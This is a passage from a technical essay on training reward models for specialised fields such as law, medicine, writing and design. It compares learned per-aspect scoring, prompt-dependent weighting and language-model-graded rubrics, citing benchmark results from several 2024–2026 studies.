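Z-Reward combines the two approaches. It has no separate heads. The input names the aspect, and the model gives a probability $q(s)$ for each possible score $s$. The final score is the average, $\mu = \sum_s s\,q(s)$, so two images can get 3.8 and 4.2 even if 4 is the most likely score for both. One part of training makes the annotator's score more probable. Another compares two images for the same prompt and penalises the difference between the predicted gap and the annotated gap:

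$$\big|(\mu_A - \mu_B) - (r_A - r_B)\big|$$

Jin and colleagues chose this loss over a Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the predicted gap widens, even past the true gap. In the fluency example, the true gap is 3, so predicted gaps of 1 and 5 both have an error of 2 under their loss. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, widening the predicted gap from 1 to 5 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.007.

A model with 27 billion parameters first learned to write out its reasoning before scoring. A model with 9 billion parameters then learned to reproduce the larger model's probabilities without writing out the reasoning. The smaller model needs one token per score, while a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning needs about 750.

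The large model picked the image that people had scored higher in 74.4% of pairs before this training and 89.6% after it. The small model reached 88.6%. On pairs whose human scores differed by more than half a point, the large model improved from 95.4% to 98.9%. It could already recognise clear differences in quality, so the detailed labels helped mostly with close calls, which specialists are often hired to judge. Jin and colleagues also used the small model to train an image generator. On 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the generator's new images to its earlier ones by a net 41.3%.

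### Combining the scores

Training a generator usually requires combining the per-aspect scores into a single reward. The simplest rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, such as MQM's penalties. IntelliAsk adds its three scores with equal weight.

Fixed weights are easy to understand and change, but they show how much each aspect counts only if the scores share a scale. Suppose the scores from a fluency head trained on comparisons range over 10 points, while those from an accuracy head range over 1 point. Equal weights would make fluency count about ten times as much. Developers can fix this by putting the scores on the same scale first.

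A weighted sum also lets a high score on one aspect make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a translation that scores 10 for fluency and 0 for accuracy gets the same reward as one that scores 5 for both. Using the lowest score as the reward would prevent this, but improving any other aspect would then not raise the reward.

Developers can also learn the weights from overall preferences. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to the combined score:

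$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

In this formula, $w_k$ is the single weight on aspect $k$. For the two drafts, the sum is $3w_{\text{fluency}} - 4w_{\text{accuracy}}$. A fluency weight of 0.2 and an accuracy weight of 0.8 give a 93% chance that a judge prefers B, and swapping the weights gives an 83% chance that the judge prefers A. Fitting the weights means finding the values that best predict the choices in the data.

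If experts score the separate aspects but lay annotators give the overall preferences, the reward model will learn to score faults like an expert but weight them like a lay reader. For the model to learn experts' weights, developers also need experts' overall choices on outputs that have scores for every aspect.

Even expert weights can't be right for every request. Spelling matters a lot on a wedding invitation and hardly at all in a picture with no text. The third approach sets the weights according to the prompt.

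### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in ArmoRM, a text reward model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and froze its network.

They then trained a layer with 19 outputs, one for each kind of rating in eight public datasets. The ratings include helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. Wang and colleagues converted all of them to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the regression loss, skipping any ratings an answer lacked. They kept similar ratings from different datasets separate because the judges had followed different instructions. They trained only this last layer, which they could do on an ordinary processor.

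Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would favour long answers. One of the 19 scores measures verbosity itself, and Wang and colleagues used it to correct the others:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

For each aspect, they chose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. An answer that scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity ends up with 0.35. A shorter answer that scores 0.70 and 0.5 ends up with 0.45, so it now ranks higher. The correction can also unfairly penalize long answers that score well because they contain more of what the user needs.

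The last part is the gate, a small network that sees only the prompt and gives each aspect a weight. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k'(x,y)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives to aspect $k$. For a prompt that might lead to a dangerous answer, the gate can put most of the weight on safety. For a mathematics problem, it can give more weight to correctness. It can't favour one answer over another directly, because both answers to a prompt get the same weights.

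Wang and colleagues trained the gate on roughly a million preference pairs, with everything else frozen. They used the Bradley–Terry loss but multiplied the reward by a constant that started at 100 and changed during training. Rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 differ by small amounts, and a gap of 0.05 would mean only a 51% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer without the multiplier, compared with 99% when the multiplier is 100.

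ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, up from 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from, and almost matched a reward model with 340 billion parameters. It gained most on difficult chat questions and reasoning, while its score on ordinary chat fell slightly. Some of the improvement may come from the extra preference data used to train the gate rather than from scoring aspects separately, and the published comparison doesn't isolate either effect. The comparison also isn't a test of expert labels, because the ratings came partly from about 200 ordinary annotators and partly from GPT-4.

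Chen and colleagues separated these effects in their 2026 model, VL-MDR, which judges answers to questions about images. It has 21 aspects, such as counting objects, locating them and reading diagrams. A gate picks the three that matter most for each question and weights them. The researchers trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs:

| Version | Labels by aspect | Gate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
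| One overall score | No | No | 64.6% |
| 21 scores | No | Yes | 68.7% |
| 7 broader scores | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| 21 scores | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| 21 scores | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |

Giving the model 21 scores and a gate, without any preference labels by aspect, produced about two-thirds of the improvement over a single score. Adding those labels gained another 2.1 points. With the labels, the gate contributed 1.0 point. The labels came from three vision-language models, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original preference. Expert labels might add more, particularly where such models are wrong.

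### LexReward and the merging of legal aspects

In *LexReward* (September 2026), Cai, Dai and colleagues apply the idea to Chinese law. They worked with legal experts, who set out what a good legal answer requires and then examined the mistakes in language models' answers. This work produced three aspects of quality. *Style* is whether the legal language is precise and objective. *Element* is whether the answer includes the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. *Chain* is whether the reasoning is complete, correct, in order and free of repetition.

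The lawyers shaped the list but didn't label the training data. A formula scores style by measuring how closely an answer resembles real court judgments in features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores the legal elements. It also scores the reasoning, except where a task prescribes the steps and a program can check them. The researchers had five language models answer each question, then made training pairs from answers with different scores.

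Cai and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each aspect with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network. Running three reward models is expensive, so they also tried merging them by adding up the changes that training had made to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d \lambda_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0), \qquad \lambda_d = 1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the set of starting weights and $\theta_d$ is the set of weights after training on aspect $d$. If one weight starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.52 in the style model, 0.49 in the element model and 0.50 in the chain model, its merged value is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.51. Adding the changes seemed reasonable because they barely overlapped. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.03.

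The table compares these models with a general reward model, the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that uses the same base network. The style test measures how often a model picks a reference text over a machine-written one. The other two tests measure the quality of the answers each model picks as the best of five.

| Method | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average answer | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
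| The scoring rules themselves | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Skywork, general | 78.5 | **68.0** | 50.2 |
| LexReward, one model per aspect | **81.8** | 66.3 | **50.5** |
| LexReward, merged | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

The reward models for single aspects did better than the rules that had labelled their training data. Cai and colleagues think this is because the rules often give several answers the same score, while a trained model can still tell them apart.

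Merging worked for legal elements but failed for style and reasoning. The merged model lost 12 points on style, and on reasoning it lost more than two-thirds of its gain over the average answer. Evidently, changes that barely overlap can still interfere with each other. Cai and colleagues call combining the aspects an open challenge.

The comparison with Skywork weakens the case for specialised reward models. Skywork's general model, which had no special legal training, was clearly better than LexReward on legal elements, slightly worse on style, and about equal on reasoning. LexReward needed far less data, with only 2,244 pairs for the element model, which is an advantage when building a legal reward model from scratch. But nobody has to start from scratch, because Skywork's model is publicly available. The base network also matters, since another Skywork model, built on Llama, scored only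 52.5 on style and 57.6 on elements.

The single-aspect reward models were useful in training. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a generator for each aspect, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with the matching reward model. The element score rose from 60.6 to 66.7, compared with 60.9 when the reward checked only the final answer. The style score rose from 7.3 to 8.5 out of 10, though half of that test measures similarity to real court texts, which the style labels also measured. The reasoning score barely improved, from 56.0 to 56.4.

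Each of these generators was trained on one aspect, and the published results give its score only on that aspect, so a generator that learned to sound more like a judge might also have become worse at citing the right statute. Cai and colleagues also didn't train a generator with Skywork's model as the reward, so a general reward model might have done just as well.

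## The case for written expert criteria graded by a language model

LexReward's criteria came from lawyers, but its training labels came from software. Supporters of written criteria would go further and not train a reward model. Experts would instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading an output, or supply reference answers from which a language model can derive one. A language-model judge would then score the generator's outputs against the rubric.

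People can read a rubric, which makes it easy to correct. If a generator keeps drafting contracts without a governing-law clause, a lawyer can check whether any criterion covers this and add one if not. With a learned reward model, the lawyer would have to label new examples and hope the network learned to penalize the omission. A language model can also apply one criterion to any number of outputs, while a human label covers only the outputs that the expert saw.

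A language model can grade responses cheaply. In *Autorubric* (2026), a training experiment used the system's scores on 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, and the judge cost about $12 for the whole run. Writing the criteria costs much more. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 of them for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that expert rubrics can assess qualities that simple scripts can't, though their employer, Surge AI, sells expert-made data. According to the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, teaching a model a single skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. So rubrics may reduce the number of labels needed but still require many experts.

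### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of this cost by having language models write the rubrics. For each prompt, a model reads a reference answer and writes an average of 7.5 criteria, each of which a judge can check separately with a yes or no. The model also labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. A shortened version of the rubric is below, with the weights the researchers gave each label in training.

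| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

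Explicit aggregation adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one answer shows all its working but recommends the full 780 mEq. A lenient judge might credit it with the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the base deficit, for a score of 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. Another answer recommends 150 mEq, explains why and mentions the risk, but shows no working. It scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, which is lower even though the first answer's dose is five times the recommended one. A developer could raise the weight on the dose, but they would have to foresee problems like this for thousands of prompts.

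Implicit aggregation leaves the weighing to the judge, which reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the overdose as decisive. This method gave the best results overall, but it loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive, because nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

The scores then go into a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the group's average:

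$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In a group of four answers with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the values of $A_i$ would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Under explicit aggregation, a criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all of them fail, adds the same amount to every score. It therefore doesn't affect which answers training favours, however much it matters to an expert. This may help explain why training in *Autorubric* improved style, phrasing and format most, while the generator still failed some criteria on content and facts.

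Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated generator, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they also trained it on simple ratings, where the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Relative to this baseline, rubrics with implicit aggregation improved the medical score on HealthBench by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%, both in relative terms. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt worked less well.

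The medical gain may be partly an artefact of the grading. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and testing, so the generator may have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. The science test avoids this problem because it has fixed correct answers.

A smaller experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

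| Training reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and using both helped most. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for rubrics that a model derived from reference answers. This suggests that experts could write good answers and let a model derive the criteria from them.

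In a similar experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost as high as the physicians' rubrics. This weakens their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial. A general model may already be able to supply most of what a medical rubric needs. The importance labels didn't help either, as removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

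### Rubrics that make judging worse

A rubric can also mislead a judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers, with and without rubrics it had written. They tested it on JudgeBench, which contains 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains about 10,200 choices made by chatbot users.

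| Guidance for the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Repaired rubric, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Repaired rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

With a rubric written from the prompt alone, the judge scored below chance on JudgeBench. Ties may explain part of the low score, because two answers that meet the same broad criteria get the same total. A language model wrote these rubrics, so the result doesn't show that expert rubrics are harmful. But an expert who writes criteria before seeing any answers could also make them too broad to distinguish good answers from better ones.

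To repair a rubric, Shen and colleagues start with eight sample answers to the prompt. A language model proposes criteria and splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet. "Gives safe advice", for example, might become separate checks on the dose, the warning and when to see a doctor. One filter removes criteria that largely repeat others, and another removes those that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

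Adding criteria helps only if they bring new information. Suppose $m$ criteria have equal weight and are equally informative. Each points towards the better answer with average strength $\mu$, its errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. Shen and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

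The second fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. If the errors are uncorrelated, 20 criteria count as 20. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as only 1.9, and adding more criteria can never raise the total above 2. A long rubric can therefore contain little more information than a short one.

The last step gives overlapping criteria less weight. The weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is unrelated to both. The first two get a weight of 0.73 each, and the third gets 1. The overlapping pair has 59% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weights, so this step reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. The method needs no human labels, because developers can estimate the overlap from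 the judge's scores.

The filter that deletes criteria favouring the weaker model is harder to defend in specialised fields. Shen and colleagues warn that it can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend switching it off or replacing it there. Creative writing may be another such case. A novelist's criterion against over-explained prose could favour the weaker model's plainer text, and the filter would then delete it even though experts care about it.

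The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0% before training, 66.9% after training with ordinary rubrics based on sample answers, and 71.1% after training with the repaired ones. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-4B were 77.9%, 79.2% and 82.8%.

Models are getting better at writing criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics for a task, keeps the one that best separates sample answers, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Scores from these rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did. In HealthBench training, Rubricon beat Shen and colleagues' method by 4.5%.

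The remaining gap may lie in unusual cases. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated the completeness of rubrics for software agents from 1 to 5. Expert-designed rubrics averaged 4.5 and generated ones 4.1. The generated rubrics sometimes missed specialised problems, such as how to handle a website's limit on how often an agent can send requests.

### Learning the criteria from experts' work

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to get expert criteria without asking experts to write any. They removed one section from published computer-science papers and had language models write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. With rubrics written by a standard procedure that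 GPT-5.6 designed, the model's version scored higher every time.

This is a failure only if the originals are better. That seems likely for carefully chosen papers, but Li and colleagues assumed it without asking independent readers to compare the two versions.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), builds this assumption into the rubrics. A language model writes a rubric for each paper, following a set of instructions called a meta-prompt. A judge scores the original and the machine's version against that rubric. Another language model then looks at the cases where the machine scored higher and revises the meta-prompt to widen the gap in the original's favour. Li and colleagues told it to base that gap on real quality, not superficial signs that a person wrote the text.

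They first tried seven rounds of revision using 52 sections from 13 papers. On the five papers kept out of the revisions, the human originals went from scoring an average of 4.2 points below the machine's text to 2.76 points above it. This was mostly because the machine's score fell by almost 5 points, while the originals gained less than 2.

The early rubrics were checklists of everything a paper contained. Introductions scored higher if they summarised the whole paper, and lost marks for details that had been left out on purpose. The revised rubrics give credit to a section that does its own job, includes what matters and is brief. Deciding which claims to leave out takes more writing experience than listing them.

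The researchers then used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round of training, they made a second rubric procedure to find the model's remaining faults, and trained it again with both procedures. They kept a third procedure for testing. In the table, the original human text always scores 10.

| Rubrics | Before training | After round one | After round two |
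|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, not used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The first round mostly taught the model to satisfy the first set of criteria. Its score on the second set fell sharply, and its score on the third didn't change. The second round reversed the drop and raised the score on the third set, which was still unused, to 9.6, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's. So a single fixed rubric was not enough, even though experts had worked on it.

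Human readers also saw an improvement. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. They preferred the trained model by 19 to 1 in a similar comparison on story continuations, where the training rubrics were based on prize-winning authors.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced on X in September that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgements and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. The judges had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. This is a more serious problem than the small number of judgements, since chance would rarely produce results as lopsided as 16 to 2. The judges also compared the trained model only with its own starting point, not with the human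 originals or stronger models. The other scores come from rubrics made by the same team.

The results on other kinds of writing were uneven. On the stories, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the best frontier model's 6.8. On sections of Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge they used in training. A good criterion is of little use if the judge can't tell whether the text meets it, and in a separate test, the weakest of several judges still preferred machine text to human text for stories and Wikipedia, even with the learned rubrics.

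The rubric scores for stories also did not reflect a large change in style. The model's sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation brought the average down to 20, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

### Where expert knowledge enters

Written criteria and learned per-aspect scores can use the same list of aspects, but they differ in what the experts supply and what turns it into a score.

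| Method | Experts supply | Scores come from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned per-aspect scores | Judgements of actual outputs | A network trained on those judgements | Labels are noisy or scarce, or the network learns features that merely accompany good work |
| Written rubrics | Criteria or model answers | A language-model judge | The rubric leaves something out, or the judge misapplies it |
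| RL-XAR | Finished work | A judge using learned rubrics | The rubrics reward traits of human text that have nothing to do with quality |

A fiction writer who labels passages for cliché doesn't have to define it, and a reward model can learn from the examples. But the reward model may learn to penalise all similes, because many of the clichés it saw were similes. If the writer instead puts "avoids cliché" in a rubric, no labelled passages are needed, but the language model grading the text has to recognise clichés by its own standards. If it rates a worn-out phrase as elegant, the criterion has no effect. Experts may also be unable to put everything they look for into words.

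If a learned score is wrong, developers need more or better labels, but if a rubric score is wrong, they first have to find out whether the criteria or the judge is at fault. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also makes this distinction. One way to find out is to have an expert grade some outputs with the same rubric. If the expert's scores look right and the judge's don't, rewriting the criteria may not help, and they may need a stronger judge.

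Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, compared rubric-based judges with expert graders and found average errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points. The best judge did about as well as a small group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. How much such errors matter in training depends on whether they are the same for every answer to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so if a judge scores every answer 15 points too high, the error cancels out. But if only the answers that sound confident get the extra 15 points, the generator is trained to sound confident.

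## Whether general reward models fail in specialised domains

The argument for expert labels assumes that general reward models often fail in fields such as writing and design. If they do, the cause matters, because some causes would be much easier to fix than others.

### Four possible causes

One possible cause of failure is that annotators can't see the faults. Suppose a poster's headline is hardly larger than its small print. A designer sees that nothing shows the reader where to look first, while a lay annotator may notice nothing wrong and choose by colour. That choice contains no information about visual hierarchy, and collecting more like it wouldn't help. If this is the main cause, general reward models should do fairly well on qualities that anyone can see and score near chance on those that only trained people notice. A better base model might still help if it has learned about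 typography from books and web pages.

Annotators may instead see the same faults as experts but weigh them differently, for example by preferring a fluent mistranslation to a stiff but accurate version. If so, a general model should do well when it scores one aspect at a time, and its overall judgements should be wrong mainly where aspects conflict. This would be the easiest problem to fix, because a developer would need only enough expert choices to fit new weights.

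A reward model may also have learned shortcuts. If longer or more polished answers usually win in the training data, the model may reward length and polish even where experts dislike them. The clearest sign of a shortcut is accuracy well below 50%. A model with no information about a field would still pick the better of two outputs half the time by chance, so a model that is right only 20% of the time must be favouring a feature that is more common in worse outputs.

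Finally, the training pairs may have been too easy. Annotators often compare a good output with a bad one, while a publisher or design studio has to choose between competent ones. Suppose two outputs differ in true quality by $d$, and the reward model's score for each has a random error with standard deviation $s$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the model ranks the two correctly is

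$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$, the model is right 98% of the time when the gap is 3 and 64% of the time when it is 0.5. The same model can therefore look excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, even if both cover the same field. Some newer benchmarks concentrate on close pairs for this reason. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), for example, leaves out any two research reports whose scores are more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale.

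A reward model also learns little about small differences in quality from easy training pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss barely changes once the model scores the better response far above the worse one. Training on pairs closer in quality would remedy this, and experts might not have to label them.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements about which of two texts is better written.

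| Dataset | Texts compared | Source of the verdict | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and machine-written stories | Majority of three experts | 144 |
| LAMP | Machine-written paragraphs, some edited by a writer or a model | Majority of three writers | 1,206 |
| Style Mimic | Paragraphs by acclaimed authors and students' imitations | Assumed: the author's is better | 300 |
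| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by acclaimed authors and machine imitations | Assumed: the author's is better | 1,120 |
| LM Arena | Two models' answers to a creative request | Users of a public website | 1,959 |

The benchmark has only 3,344 different pairs, because every dataset except LM Arena counts each pair twice, once in each order. Experts compared the texts in just 675 of these pairs.

In another 710 pairs, nobody judged which text was better. It's reasonable to assume that Alice Munro wrote better than GPT-4o, but less safe to assume that an acclaimed author always writes better than a trained student working from a detailed summary. In one Style Mimic pair, Cheryl Strayed describes a mother's death in short, repetitive fragments. Some good judges might prefer the student's version, which compares the mother's eyes to a frozen lake and develops the image over several sentences.

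Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained their own Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on LAMP. They used 1,000 of their 1,282 training examples, each a paragraph before and after a writer's edits. One head of the network scores a paragraph from 1 to 10, and another compares two paragraphs. WQRM judges overall quality, so it can be used to test whether expert labels help, but not whether scoring aspects separately does.

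The table shows the percentage of judgements each system got right. Skywork is the first-generation model, trained on about 80,000 pairs. The averages give each dataset equal weight, and the last column leaves out Synthetic Mirror.

| System | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average | Without Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 | 67.9 |
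| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 |

Skywork had scored 93% on RewardBench, so 60.5% is a large drop. WQRM did much better after training on only 1,000 pairs.

However, part of WQRM's lead comes from recognising AI-generated text. Pangram only detects such text and doesn't judge quality, yet it got every Synthetic Mirror pair right and had a higher average than Skywork or o3. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

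WQRM also has an advantage on LAMP, because its training pairs came from the same project. If LAMP is left out too, o3 averages 70.8% on the remaining three datasets, WQRM 66.3% and Skywork 52.6%. The best evidence for expert training is therefore LAMP, where WQRM scored 18 points higher than Skywork and 31 points higher than o3. LAMP is an important test because it has the most expert verdicts and the texts in each pair are similar, but what WQRM learned from it may partly be the taste of one group of writers.

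On LM Arena, WQRM did no better than chance. This may be because website users and trained writers want different things, but noisy labels could also explain it. The highest-scoring system, o3, reached only 59.6%. A company that wants to please ordinary chatbot users has little reason to use WQRM.

The results suggest that different systems fail for different reasons. GPT-4o chose the acclaimed author's paragraph over a machine imitation only 7.5% of the time. Position bias can't explain this, because a model that always chose the first paragraph would score 50%. GPT-4o must have preferred something about machine prose. In one published example, a language model preferred a machine imitation to a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. It praised the imitation's emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. The model seems to have used polish as a shortcut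 for judging quality.

Skywork's results look more like the effect of training on easy pairs. It did well when one text was by an acclaimed author and the other by a machine, but was close to chance on LAMP, where both texts began as the same machine draft. Easy training pairs don't explain its 34% on Style Mimic, which is too far below chance to be bad luck. If the authors' paragraphs really are better, Skywork must reward something about the students' imitations.

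The same expert labels can produce very different reward models, depending on the training method. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than WQRM, on the same data. It averaged 47.9% accuracy when trained on the writers' scores and 57.6% when trained on pairs. Accuracy with pairs rose to 70.2% when the training examples also included explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided by a few examples from two professional writers.

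### Choosing the best of 20 revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether WQRM could select better writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the two models fine-tuned on writers' edits then revised each draft 20 times. The researchers discarded any revision that WQRM scored below the draft. From the rest, they took the highest-scoring revision and another at random. Nine professional writers ranked these two revisions and the draft, with three writers judging each set.

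The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Revising a draft therefore helped a little, and choosing the highest-scoring revision helped much more. That revision ranked best in all three kinds of writing, most clearly in fiction, which made up most of WQRM's training data.

WQRM and the writers agreed on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when WQRM's scores differed by more than 1 point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. So WQRM is also less reliable when scores are close, but its choices can be trusted more as the gap widens. It can detect small improvements too. When the researchers applied a writer's edits to a draft one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit.

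The experiment doesn't compare WQRM with a general reward model such as Skywork, which might have selected revisions just as well. WQRM may also have a shortcut of its own, which is to score text higher for being shorter. In a published example, a draft of about 275 words scores 3.3, and its highest-scoring revision, at about 175 words, scores 6.8. The writers preferred the shorter version, and cutting often improves prose, so this example can't show whether WQRM rewards quality or brevity. The researchers didn't test for this.

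They later retrained WQRM with 180 paragraphs by published writers, giving every paragraph by an acclaimed author a 10 and every paragraph by a creative-writing student a 7.5. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for acclaimed authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 for language models given short prompts. This is weak evidence about quality, because the training scores depended on who had written each paragraph. The newest models reached about 7.0 when the prompt supplied detailed content. This result is more useful because it shows that, by this measure, much of their weakness was in deciding what to write.

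### Designers' choices in TASTE

Zhu and colleagues' designer TASTE, released in May 2026, covers graphic design and is unrelated to a dataset of research proposals with the same name. Ten professional designers judged images that four recent generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) made from prompts for posters, logos, invitations and other common commercial work. Five designers judged how well the images matched a description of the style, and the other five judged how well they matched a description of the layout and content. Each designer worked for 13 to 16 hours at about $90 an hour.

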